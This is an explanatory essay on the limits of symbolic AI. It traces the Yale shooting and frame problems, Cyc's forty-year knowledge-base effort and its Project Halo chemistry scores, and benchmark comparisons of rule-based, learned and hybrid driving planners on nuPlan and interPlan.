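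Some logicians did not see why the Yale shooting problem drew so much attention. Hayes wrote in a 1998 online debate that it had never impressed him because it did not seem to be a problem. His opponent, Murray Shanahan, distinguished the story, in which the effects of the actions are clear, from the difficulty it exposes in certain approaches to the frame problem (Shanahan and Hayes, 1998).

### Repairs to the logic

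People read the story forwards, and the most direct repair builds that into the logic. Yoav Shoham proposed chronological minimization, which applies the assumptions of normality in order of time, so that abnormalities occur as late as possible. The two models first differ at the wait, which is abnormal only in the unintended model, so the logic prefers the intended model, in which the victim dies. The published versions of circumscription could not express this preference, because set inclusion ignores time. Shoham therefore designed a new logic, and Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that an author could specify the order in which to minimize.

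Hanks and McDermott doubted that such extensions explained anything. Circumscription had been appealing because it promised sensible conclusions from one general principle, whatever the subject. With the extensions, its users first had to work out which conclusions were sensible and then find an ordering that produced them. In Hanks and McDermott's view, the ordering was the real theory of reasoning, and the circumscription axioms usually ended up as "hopefully harmless decorations".

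Reiter's solution does without nonmonotonic logic. For each changeable fact F the author writes one successor-state axiom, which gives every way in which F can be true after an event:

F(result(e, s)) ↔ γ⁺(e, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(e, s))

Here γ⁺ lists all the conditions under which the event e makes F true, and γ⁻ all those under which it makes F false. F is true afterwards if and only if the event made it true, or it was true already and the event did not make it false. With an unloading event added for illustration, the axioms for the gun and the victim are:

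```
loaded after e   if and only if   e = load,
                                  or loaded before and e is not unload

alive after e    if and only if   alive before
                                  and not (e = shoot and loaded before)
```

Loading makes the gun loaded in S1. Waiting is a different event from unloading, so the gun is still loaded in S2. The shot then makes "alive" false in S3. This is ordinary deduction with one possible result. The robot with 200 properties now needs 200 axioms instead of nearly 20,000, although each may be longer.

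The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, reaches the same answer with a record of events and their times. In a simplified version:

```
holds_at(F, T2)      if  happens(E, T1) and initiates(E, F)
                         and T1 < T2 and not clipped(T1, F, T2)

clipped(T1, F, T2)   if  happens(E, T) and terminates(E, F)
                         and T1 < T and T < T2
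```

Once an event makes a fact true, the fact stays true until another event makes it false. To decide whether the gun is loaded at the time of the shot, the program looks for an event after the loading that would have unloaded it. Finding none, it uses negation as failure, as the library engine did with Ada's fines, and concludes that the gun is still loaded. Shanahan later developed a version of the event calculus based on circumscription, which minimizes events and their effects before adding the rule that facts persist. This order rules out solutions that avoid an abnormality at the shot by placing one during the wait.

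Baker and Ginsberg proposed another repair, based on the idea that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about. They wrote that the shooting problem had already prompted so many responses that it was hard to imagine what another could contribute.

These methods solve the frame problem when the author knows which events can occur and what each can change. A full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, random effects, continuous change and indirect consequences, but researchers have found several that are good enough for logic-based AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved". In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus likewise counted reasoning about time among the few kinds of common-sense reasoning that researchers understood well.

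### Causes nobody wrote down

Suppose that during the wait a friend of the victim secretly takes out the bullets. The friend does not appear in the axioms, so all these repaired theories wrongly imply that the victim is dead. The "if and only if" in a successor-state axiom amounts to a closed-world assumption about causes, so anything the author left out of γ⁺ and γ⁻ is treated as having no effect. Reiter called his approach "a simple solution (sometimes)" in the title of a 1991 paper.

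If a witness then reports that the victim is alive, the report contradicts Reiter's axioms, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. Chronological minimization works better here because, with the added axiom that nobody is both dead and alive, it implies that the gun became unloaded during the wait. But if the story has three waits in a row, the method places the unloading in the last one, though nothing in the witness's report supports the last wait over the first. This happens because the method puts abnormalities as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott also conceded that if several years passed before the shot, one might reasonably assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

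The story leaves out the qualification problem because axiom 3 has no exceptions. A shot from a loaded gun always kills, even if it misses or the victim is wearing a bulletproof vest. An author could add "unless something is abnormal about the shot" and list the vest as an abnormality. This would improve on classical logic, because the program could predict the outcome without first proving that there was no vest, and the author could add misfires and blanks later. But if the victim is wearing a vest and no fact in the program records it, the program will predict a death with no sign that anything is wrong. Even with default rules, MYCIN would have assumed that the cholera patient was normal in every respect its rules did not mention.

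Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on the setting, as another of McCarthy's examples, in *COMMON SENSE REASONING*, suggests. A customer orders a bird cage, the builder makes it without a top, and the customer refuses to pay. A judge will side with the customer. If the cage has a top and the customer complains that the bird is a penguin, the judge will side with the builder, because the customer should have said so. The default that a bird can fly is here a convention about who must mention exceptions, and it works even if most pet birds are penguins. No such convention covers a wet runway or an infection. In those cases circumscription is only a "rule of conjecture", as McCarthy called it when discussing the river puzzle. He had written in 1977 that nobody had yet studied when such conjectures were plausible.

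### Dennett's robots and Dreyfus's regress

Philosophers gave the frame problem a wider meaning. Daniel Dennett asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs could keep them roughly true as it acted. His later essay "Cognitive Wheels" illustrates the question with a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out to get the battery. It knows the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that moving the wagon will move the bomb too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. This robot has just proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting on a proof about the turning of the wheels, when the bomb goes off. A third robot, which can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, sits outside the room identifying thousands of irrelevant consequences so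 that it can ignore them.

Dennett considered this a new and deep problem about knowledge that generations of philosophers had missed. Jerry Fodor compared it to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking, and argued that no one can say in advance which facts will be relevant to an action. He also attacked the assumption that most things stay the same. If a "fridgeon" is any particle that exists while Fodor's fridge is switched on, then flipping the switch changes every particle in the universe. The default assumption that facts persist is sensible only if the predicates are well chosen, and the logic does not determine which predicates to use.

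Hubert Dreyfus objected to the natural reply that a program need consider only what is relevant, because relevance depends on context. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now clear. A program could have rules for recognizing contexts, but it would have to pick out the features that identify a context, and which features matter depends on a wider context. Dreyfus concluded that the programmer "is faced with a regress of contexts".

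Many logicians answered that this conflates two problems. Their own problem, which they had largely solved, was how to state briefly what an action does not change. The philosophers were asking how any thinker finds what is relevant, a question that need not involve logical formulas or the non-effects of actions. McDermott called his 1987 reply "We've Been Framed: Or Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem", and Dennett acknowledged that he had borrowed the researchers' term.

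McDermott also pointed out that most symbolic programs already update only the facts that an action is known to change. The robot records the cup's new position and ignores the possibility that the cup held a spoon. If it did, the robot will later look for the spoon in the wrong place, but people overlook such things too. Fodor accepted that people have limits but replied that this does not explain how they decide what to leave out.

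The logicians were right that the technical problem is separate, but their solution does not answer Dreyfus. He and his followers held that symbolic AI had succeeded only in small worlds, such as chess, where the programmer knows beforehand everything that could be relevant. A successor-state axiom requires such a world, because its author must list every event that could change the fact it describes.

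## Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

If a program fails because its programmers left something out, the natural fix is to add it. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat worked on that fix for almost forty years. In 1984 he started Cyc (pronounced "sike", from "encyclopedia") at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and the company Cycorp later took it over. Its staff wrote down in logic knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it, such as that an object can't be in two places at once.

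### Why Lenat wanted so much knowledge

Lenat's earlier program AM, his doctoral project of 1976, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting variations on them. It got as far as prime numbers but then made few further discoveries, because it could not invent new rules of thumb. A successor, EURISKO, was meant to invent them but met similar limits. Lenat concluded that a program needs a large stock of knowledge before it can learn much by itself. He expected that people would have to enter this knowledge by hand, after which the program would learn by reading and eventually make its own discoveries.

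He expected the same stock of knowledge to fix brittleness. Outside its speciality, an expert system lacks the general knowledge that a person would fall back on. If MYCIN had also contained a few facts about dehydration and time, it could in principle have inferred that the cholera patient would die before finishing a two-week course of tablets.

Understanding ordinary language takes general knowledge too. Lenat (1995) gave the example "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." "They" refers to the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators, even though the grammar is the same. In another example, Mary pours water into a teakettle and, when it whistles, pours the water into her cup. Japanese has different words for cold and hot water, so a translator must realize that the water is cold when it goes into the kettle and hot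 when it goes into the cup. Lenat maintained that statistics about which words occur together do not resolve such questions.

### Writing an assertion

CycL, Cyc's language, puts the predicate first and marks variables with a question mark. Some of the knowledge about Mary's tea might look like this, in simplified form:

```
(isa Kettle1 Teakettle)
(genls Teakettle Container)
(implies (and (isa ?K Teakettle) (whistling ?K) (contains ?K ?W))
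         (boiling ?W))
(implies (boiling ?W) (hot ?W))
```

`isa` places an individual in a collection, and `genls` places one collection inside another, so an inference engine can conclude that Mary's kettle is a container without a separate entry. (`isa`, `genls` and `implies` are part of CycL; the other predicates are invented for this example.) When the kettle whistles, the engine can infer from the third assertion that the water in it is boiling, and from the fourth that the water is hot. It still needs assertions that water poured from a kettle is the water that was in it, and that the water doesn't go cold on the way to the cup. Nothing yet establishes that the water was cold to begin with. Representing a sentence that a child understands takes half a dozen assertions, most of which would be too obvious for anyone to mention.

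### Microtheories

With millions of assertions, some are bound to contradict each other. On the ground, an unsupported cup falls, but in an orbiting spacecraft it floats. A single database cannot safely contain both rules without their conditions, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. Cyc's developers could have added "on the ground" to the first rule, but then they would have had to add it to thousands of others, along with every other condition that people take for granted.

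Instead, they divided the knowledge into microtheories, each a set of assertions that share the same assumptions. `ist` means "is true in":

```
(ist HouseholdMt (implies (unsupported ?X) (falls ?X)))
(ist OrbitMt     (implies (unsupported ?X) (floats ?X)))
(genlMt HouseholdMt ObjectsMt)
(genlMt OrbitMt     ObjectsMt)
```

The last two lines make both microtheories inherit everything in `ObjectsMt`, a more general one that might contain the rule that an object can't be in two places at once. If somebody asks about the cup in `HouseholdMt`, the engine uses the assertions there and in `ObjectsMt` but ignores those in `OrbitMt`. Each microtheory has to be consistent, but two microtheories may contradict each other.

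This keeps rules short and contradictory assertions apart, but the right microtheory must be chosen for each question. The person asking can choose it, but a program that has to choose for itself faces Dreyfus's regress of contexts. If the engine uses `HouseholdMt` to reason about the cup while the cup is in orbit, its answer will be wrong even though every step of its reasoning is valid.

### Forty years of entries

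The original plan had three stages of about ten years each, covering the knowledge base, language understanding and automated discovery. Lenat's team expected each stage to take between 200 and 1,000 person-years. In a history excerpted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the essayist Yuxi Liu put the eventual total at 2,000 person-years and $200 million for about 30 million assertions. That is equivalent to 50 people working for 40 years, at a cost of just under $7 an assertion. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) similarly claimed "tens of millions" of rules, and Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* gives more than 25 million.

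These totals are a poor guide to how much Cyc covers. According to the mailing-list post *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, the team shrank the database to a quarter of its size shortly before 1994 by removing redundancies. A general rule can replace thousands of specific facts, so Cyc can end up answering more questions with fewer assertions.

### Pratt's unasked questions

In 1994, ten years into the project, the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt brought a list of questions to test Cyc. Stanford Magazine later described him as one of the few independent experts to have questioned the system. He told the magazine that neither its reasoning nor its knowledge was as good as advertised.

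Pratt barely got to his list. The mailing-list post, which draws on his report, estimates that Cyc covered less than a third of what Lenat's optimistic accounts had led him to expect. *CYC: Building HAL*, another second-hand account, is more favourable about Cyc as an experiment, but describes it as somewhat unstable and hardly mature enough to work outside a narrow range of behaviours.

One short session is weak evidence about a system that was still growing. By the time of the post, the database had tripled to 1.4 million assertions, though the post's author doubted that this would have made a qualitative difference to what Pratt saw. The visit is better evidence of how outsiders could judge Cyc. Pratt's list of questions was a fair test because Cycorp had not written it. If the questions were too hard to be worth asking, that was also a result, although it produced no score.

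### A chemistry exam

Project Halo did produce scores. Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, hired three teams to encode about 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook in four months. One was from Cycorp, one from the German company Ontoprise, and one from the research institute SRI International with partners at Boeing and the University of Texas. Vulcan then cut off the teams' access to the systems and released 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American school pupils take for college credit.

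The systems could not read English, so the teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their own formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations neither added nor omitted information. Three chemistry professors then marked 168 answers and parts of answers, once for correctness and once for the explanation. *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004) gives the average marks. The running times are for the official exam.

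| Team | Correctness | Explanation | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% | 5 hours |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% | 2 hours |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% | 12 hours |

SRI's score was equivalent to a 3 on the AP's five-point scale, enough for credit at some good universities. Answering the questions took more than looking up facts. One asked what sodium azide, the compound that inflates car air bags, decomposes into. SRI's system used one rule to classify it as an ionic compound of two elements. It then applied a second rule, that heating such a compound splits it into those elements, and correctly answered sodium and nitrogen gas. The engineers had written both rules without seeing the question.

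Cycorp's team could not show any measurable benefit from its system's extra knowledge, which should have been an advantage if broad knowledge helps with unfamiliar problems. The system drew on 14,000 existing Cyc concepts and 1,000 new ones, and its knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of either rival's. SRI did markedly better than the others on the last part of the exam, which went slightly beyond the syllabus and sometimes called for a little common sense.

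Cycorp had some excuses. When its system could not prove an answer to a multiple-choice question, it tried to eliminate the wrong ones, and if more than one option remained, it gave them all and scored nothing. SRI also had four chemists on its team, while Cycorp's engineers had to learn the chemistry themselves. But Ontoprise had no chemists either, started from nothing, and still beat Cycorp. A better defence is that a chemistry syllabus is self-contained, so the exam was unlikely to reward everyday knowledge. The result is evidence against the hope that general knowledge would make specialist systems easier to build, but much weaker evidence about whether Cyc had common sense.

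### Where the marks went

Before the exam the teams had agreed on a classification of failures, and afterwards they assigned every lost mark to a class. Most of Ontoprise's losses were "modeling errors", according to Angele and colleagues (2003), in *Ontology-Based Query and Answering in Chemistry*. These included a typing mistake that stopped a rule from firing and a topic that no one had encoded. The second main class was the "unexpected question type". Barker and colleagues sorted SRI's losses slightly differently, but the two accounts fit together:

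| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Error or gap in the encoded knowledge | SRI's engineers asserted that only positively charged ions can be Lewis acids (substances that accept a pair of electrons), which is false |
| Unsuitable background assumption | SRI's system assumed that every question about ionic equations concerned chemicals in solution; one concerned a chemical heated to 300°C |
| Unexpected question type | Ontoprise's rules could calculate a solution's acidity from the strength of the acid, but not the strength from the acidity |
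| No reasoning about the system's own knowledge | SRI's system could not explain how the two 3s in 3HNO₃ differ, although it represented them as different things |

Adding more knowledge fully fixes only the gaps. The engineers could not correct the assumption about solutions until a case showed them that they had made it, as with the assumption about the landing gear at Warsaw. In the last two rows, the systems already contained the relevant chemistry but had no method for using it as the question required.

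One question that defeated all three systems combines several of these difficulties. It asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and then whether the value was acceptable. pH measures acidity: 7 is neutral, lower values are acidic and higher ones alkaline. For a weak acid of strength Kₐ and concentration c, the usual textbook rule gives the concentration of hydrogen ions as

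[H⁺] ≈ √(Kₐc)

With Kₐ = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and c = 10⁻⁵, this is 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a pH of 7.44. So the rule makes an acid alkaline. It goes wrong because it counts only the hydrogen ions that come from the acid, and in a solution this dilute most of them come from the water. Allowing for the water changes the formula to

[H⁺] ≈ √(Kₐc + 10⁻¹⁴)

and the pH to 6.97, very slightly acidic.

An engineer who had seen the question could have encoded the second formula in minutes. A student new to the question can still notice that 7.44 is absurd for an acid and doubt the rule. To do the same, a program must check its result against other stored knowledge and represent the rule as an approximation that holds under certain conditions. The UT-Austin Knowledge Systems Group's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems* (2004) called the systems' inability to reflect on their own reasoning one of their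 most intriguing shortcomings.

The exam may also have overstated the systems' abilities, because people translated the questions and could easily have supplied some of the understanding it was supposed to test. In one question methane "reacts with oxygen", and Ontoprise's engineer encoded this as burning. Angele and colleagues list this as a possible breach of the rules, since recognizing the reaction as combustion was part of the chemistry.

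### Is more knowledge the answer?

Lenat could accept the qualification problem and still argue for adding knowledge to Cyc. His argument did not require complete knowledge, which people don't have either. He could expect gaps to matter less as Cyc grew, because general rules would cover cases that specific rules missed.

Halo exposed two problems that this argument leaves out. First, a larger stock of knowledge takes longer to search. When the teams improved their systems after the exam and ran them again, Ontoprise's finished in 9 minutes and Cycorp's took about 27 hours. Second, encoding is expensive, at roughly $10,000 for each page of the textbook. Barker and colleagues blamed much of the slowness and error on engineers who did not know the subject, and wanted tools that would let experts write the rules themselves. Such tools would reduce the number of false statements about Lewis acids.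 They would help less with common sense, because everyone is already an expert in it and the difficulty is noticing what one knows.

Liu concluded that Cyc had failed. Lenat had repeatedly predicted that the program would soon begin to learn by itself, but by 2025 it still showed no sign of general intelligence. Liu also found that Cyc's known commercial uses relied on ordinary methods for expert systems and for combining databases, much like those sold by larger companies, and saw no evidence that its common sense gave it an advantage. The failed predictions are Liu's strongest evidence, because Lenat had set that standard himself. Liu's complaint that Cyc never performed on public benchmarks is slightly wrong, since Halo published its questions, marks and systems, but one chemistry exam is very little public testing for four decades of work.

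Cyc's defenders point to projects such as one with the Cleveland Clinic. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that doctors were to type a request for patients who had developed an infection after a certain heart operation, and the system was to find them and show its reasoning for each choice. In 2023, shortly before Lenat died, he and Gary Marcus made this transparency central to their defence of Cyc. They argued that language models produce plausible text that may be wrong, whereas a system that reasons from explicit knowledge can show every step and the source of every fact, so people can audit its conclusions. They wanted to combine the two approaches.

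Halo offers some independent support for this. Cycorp's system explained every answer it got right, and the chemists rarely found a mistake in the explanations. But they marked the explanations down because trivial steps obscured the chemistry, and some ran to more than 16 pages. An engineer looking for a faulty rule can still use an audit trail that long, but a busy doctor won't read it.

### After language models

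Language models have made Lenat's claim about statistics outdated. In 2012 researchers turned pairs of sentences like the one about the demonstrators into a formal test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which they hoped a program could not pass without common-sense knowledge. By 2019 models trained on large amounts of text, and then on this kind of problem, answered more than 90% correctly. Marcus and Ernest Davis, long-standing critics of such models, later co-wrote a history of the test, "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge". Famous examples may appear in a model's training text, so other researchers built WinoGrande, a much larger set designed to remove statistical clues. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on it, against about 94% for people, and models have improved a great deal since.

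These models learned to use everyday facts from text, such as that kettles whistle when water boils, and they cover far more of them than Cycorp's staff ever entered by hand. High scores do not establish that a model will apply this knowledge reliably in an unusual situation, but the same doubt applied to Cyc, which had no such scores.

Many researchers still want AI systems to have explicit knowledge. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge about the world, but left open how to encode and use it. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, write that the goal of a comprehensive resource like Cyc "still persists". The paper's 32 authors include Vinay Chaudhri from SRI's Halo team and Michael Witbrock from Cycorp's.

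The case for explicit knowledge has changed, though. In 1995 Lenat argued that understanding ordinary sentences required explicit knowledge. By 2021 Cycorp was stressing that machine learning finds correlations instead of causes and cannot explain its results. A language model can now write out an explanation on request, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer, whereas a Cyc proof consists of the steps that produced the conclusion.

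An inference engine can reason correctly from the false assertion that only positive ions can be Lewis acids and still reach a false answer. A chemist who reads the engine's explanation can find the assertion and correct it for every later question. This is an advantage over a model whose knowledge is spread across billions of numbers, but only if a chemist reads the explanation.

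## Rule-based and learned driving planners on unfamiliar roads

Researchers have tested rule-based and learned driving planners in the same simulated traffic. A planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides where the car should go over the next few seconds, given a map and the positions of everything nearby. In tests from 2023 and 2024, the best rule-based planner beat the learned ones on both ordinary and unusual roads, though every planner did badly on the unusual ones. Learned systems may therefore not always cope better with situations for which nobody wrote a rule, even though language models overtook Cyc at interpreting everyday sentences.

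### A formula for following the car in front

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a rule for keeping a safe distance. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to study traffic jams on German motorways. It calculates a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the vehicle ahead, and the speed Δv at which that gap is closing:

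dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the motorway study |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Speed the driver wants on an empty road | 120 km/h |
| a | Acceleration from rest on an empty road | 0.73 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable braking | 1.67 m/s² |
| T | Time gap to the vehicle ahead | 1.6 s |
| δ | How late the acceleration fades as the car nears v₀ | 4 |
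| s₀ | Gap to the vehicle ahead when both are stationary | 2 m in the example below |
| s\* | Gap the driver wants at this moment | Calculated |

On an empty road, the last term in the bracket is close to zero, so the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. Behind another vehicle, the last term grows as the actual gap shrinks below the desired one, and the car brakes. The desired gap increases with the closing speed, so the car starts to brake early for a stationary obstacle.

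Suppose a car is travelling through a town at its desired speed of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), and a van is parked in its lane 100 m ahead. With the other values from the table, the desired gap is

s\* = 2 + 22 + 88 = 112 m

and the acceleration is 0.73 × (1 − 1 − (112/100)²), or about −0.9 m/s², which is gentle braking. The car slows down and comes to rest 2 m behind the van. Its speed is now zero, so s\* is just s₀, and the acceleration is

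0.73 × (1 − 0 − (2/2)²) = 0

If the car had stopped 4 m short of the van, the formula would have given a positive acceleration and the car would have crept forward. At 2 m the formula gives zero, and it will keep giving zero while the van is parked, so the car stays where it is. A person would check for oncoming traffic and drive round. But the formula's only output is acceleration along the lane, and none of its inputs distinguishes a parked van from a car waiting at a red light.

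This is purely a failure of adaptability. The gap and both speeds are correct, and the car doesn't hit anything, but the domain assumption that the vehicle ahead will eventually move is false. Treiber and colleagues didn't need to question this assumption because they studied only traffic in which changing lanes doesn't matter.

### Ordinary traffic

nuPlan is a driving simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each scenario starts from a recorded moment and lasts 15 seconds. In closed-loop tests the planner controls the car, so it has to deal with the results of its own decisions. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the car, in which case the IDM drives them. The simulator awards up to 100 points for progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and staying well clear of collisions. It then multiplies the total by a set of penalties, and causing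 a collision usually reduces the score to zero.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran several planners through 1,118 of these scenarios, a set known as Val14:

| Planner | Type | Score, reactive traffic | Score, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 50 |
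| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 59 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 93 |

PDM-Closed is the team's extension of the IDM. It generates 15 candidate paths by running the formula at five target speeds along three lines, the centre of the lane and a metre to either side of it. It assumes that everything else will keep its current speed and direction, simulates four seconds of each candidate, scores the results and picks the best. If even the best path would lead to a collision within two seconds, a fallback rule applies the brakes.

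A version with a learned component won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. The component's purpose was to predict more accurately what the human driver had done over eight seconds, which the challenge also scored. It adjusted only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car's controls do not use, so the rules alone determined how the car drove.

The learned planners had trained on the same kind of prediction, which prepared them poorly for driving. PDM-Open, a small neural network, predicted the human driver best, scoring 86 out of 100 against PDM-Closed's 42. But in one scenario that Dauner and colleagues illustrate, its small errors accumulated until it drove off the road. Each error takes the car further from where the human driver was, and so from the situations in the training data. A learned planner can therefore end up in an unfamiliar situation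 even on an ordinary street.

The comparison favoured PDM-Closed in one respect, because it chose paths by nearly the same criteria that nuPlan used to score it, while the learned planners had been trained to imitate people. But the plain IDM had no such advantage and still beat every learned planner, though it beat PlanCNN by only three to five points.

### Roadworks, crashed cars and lane changes

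PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so its score of over 90 suggests that nuPlan's scenarios seldom require lane changes. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) looked for harder cases among the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 28 of them, the low score came from a simulator problem, such as the car starting off the road, an object appearing from nowhere, or another vehicle running a red light. In 13 more, the planner made a basic mistake, such as getting stuck at a stop line. None involved negotiating a lane change with other drivers.

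The team therefore built a benchmark, interPlan, by altering recorded nuPlan scenes. They added traffic cones, parked vehicles, crashed cars, and pedestrians who step into the road as the car approaches. In other scenes they moved the destination so that the car had to change lanes, and varied how dense the traffic was and how readily other drivers gave way. The benchmark has eight types of scene with ten examples of each, and none of the planners had trained on them. A car that gets stuck in front of an obstacle scores zero. The simulator doesn't penalize driving in the oncoming lane when that is the only way past.

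| Planner | Type | interPlan score | Overtaking a parked vehicle | Passing an accident | Lane changes: reached the right lane | Lane changes: no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 4 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 47% |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 10 | 0 | 0 | 17% | 67% |
| GameFormer | Learned | 11 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 87% |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 25 | 8 | 0 | 40% | 43% |
| DTPP | Learned | 25 | 0 | 18 | 33% | 93% |
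| IDM | Rules | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| IDM with a lane-change rule | Rules | 31 | 0 | 0 | 52% | 80% |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 9 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| PDM-Closed with a language model | Hybrid | 53 | 28 | 20 | 43% | 87% |

The IDM scored zero for overtaking a parked vehicle, as the worked example suggests. PDM-Closed overtook the vehicle only in the easiest scene, which had no oncoming traffic. PDM-Open, which ignores other vehicles, also got past once, but only because it failed to follow a bend and happened to miss the parked vehicle.

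The total scores overstate how well the rule-based planners did. PDM-Closed failed to reach the correct lane in all 30 lane-change scenes, yet it averaged 62 on them for driving smoothly and safely in the wrong one. Those scenes supplied more than half of its total. On the other 50 scenes it averaged about 30, still the best of the planners without a language model. The plain IDM averaged only 13 on them, behind PDM-Open at 23 and DTPP at 18. The interPlan results therefore don't show that rule-based planners in general cope better with unfamiliar roads, but they do show that learning didn't solve the problem, since no learned planner averaged even 25 on those 50 scenes.

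The two kinds of planner also failed differently. In the lane-change scenes, PDM-Closed and the IDM stayed in their lane without hitting anything, while several learned planners collided with other vehicles or left the road. PDM-Closed and the IDM stayed in their lane because they had no rule for changing lanes. With such a rule, the IDM reached the correct lane about half the time but had collisions in a fifth of the scenes, some because it wrongly predicted that vehicles approaching from behind would brake.

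In the hybrid, a language model reads a description of the scene once a second and chooses one of five actions, such as merging left or overtaking. PDM-Closed then works out the path. The best version used Llama-7B, a small language model for 2024. With GPT-3.5, the hybrid scored 40, slightly worse than PDM-Closed alone. Hallgarten and colleagues saw it switch back and forth between overtaking and waiting until it got stuck. Language models that plotted the path themselves scored 16 to 22.

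### Results from 2025 and 2026

Learned planners have since overtaken PDM-Closed on ordinary roads. In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) report that GIGAFLOW, a learned planner from 2025, scores 93.8 on Val14 with reactive traffic, against 92.1 for PDM-Closed. GIGAFLOW was trained without nuPlan's recordings, by practising in simulated traffic with other drivers that were also learning. A planner that practises this way has to recover from its own errors, which it cannot learn from recordings of good driving alone. That may be why GIGAFLOW avoids the drift that affected PDM-Open.

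The largest improvement on interPlan has come from better rules. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) starts with PDM-Closed and removes the restrictions that left it stuck. PDM-Closed works out its possible routes only once, at the start of a run, and a comment in its published code lists the conditions for replanning as unfinished work. The new planner, RAD, replans at every step, considers neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones, and favours paths that end nearer the destination. When it detects a blockage, it reduces the penalties for driving on the wrong side or leaving the permitted area. The car behind the parked van needed this change.

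| Planner | Type | Val14, reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (2023) | Rules | 92.1 | 42 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 85.4 | 37 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | 93.8 | No score given |
| LAD | Learned, with a language model | 78.4 | 40 |
| RAD | Mostly rules | 92.3 | 72 |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 94.2 | 54 |
| RAD-LAD | Hybrid | 92.4 | 74 |

RAD is only "mostly" rule-based because some of its candidate paths come from recordings of human driving. Adding the learned planner LAD raised the score by two points, which is less than the value of two of the 80 scenes.

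Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many scenarios considered hard are hard only for a planner that cannot change lanes. They also cite results on Test14-hard, a set of recorded scenes chosen because PDM-Closed did badly on them, where RAD scores 80.5 and PDM-Closed 75.2. Changing lanes is a general skill, so RAD's improvement does not come only from fitting rules to a test. A newer learned planner with a refinement step scores slightly higher than RAD, at 82.2, according to *MISTY* (2026).

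But RAD's score of 72 doesn't measure how well rules handle the unforeseen, because by 2026 interPlan had been public for two years and anyone writing rules could look up its eight types of scene. Passing a parked van, like fluid replacement for cholera, was easy to add once somebody had pointed out that it was missing. The learned planners had not trained on such scenes, so their scores are a better test of unfamiliar cases. The best of them still scores slightly below PDM-Closed on interPlan.

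Mosaic runs the rule-based PDM-Closed alongside a mostly learned planner and uses rules to choose between their paths. It rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds and takes the better of what remains. If it rejects both, the car makes an emergency stop. Without this check, the number of collisions it caused on Val14 rose from 16 to 40. In the scenes with crashed cars, each planner scored zero by itself but the combination scored 30, because the car could switch between them as the scene developed. It still did poorly in roadworks, with a score of 18.

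### From the simulator to the road

A simulator can test every planner in the same dangerous situation without endangering anyone. nuPlan also gives each planner the exact position of everything around it, so errors in planning can be separated from errors in perception. A planner that can't get round a parked van under those conditions is unlikely to manage it with a camera's uncertain estimate of the van's position.

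Success in the nuPlan simulator is weaker evidence of how a planner will drive on real roads, because nuPlan supplies correct positions and labels, so the planner cannot mistake one thing for another. Real cars have to identify objects and events from their sensors, and errors in identification contributed to collisions in Tempe and San Francisco. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that PDM-Closed relies on detailed maps and precise perception that may not be available on real roads. They also acknowledge that other teams had driven real cars with learned planners, while doing so with rule-based planners remained a major challenge.

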